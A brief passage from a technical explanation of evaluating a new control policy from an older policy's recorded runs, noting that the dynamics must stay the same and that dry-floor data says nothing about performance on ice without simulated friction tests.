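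Finally, the real dynamics must stay the same, and the recorded runs must be independent, with starting states drawn from the same distribution. If the older policy collected its data on dry floors, a pass gives no evidence about the new policy's cost on ice. For conditions missing from the recordings, the engineer still has to rely on simulated tests over a range of friction values.
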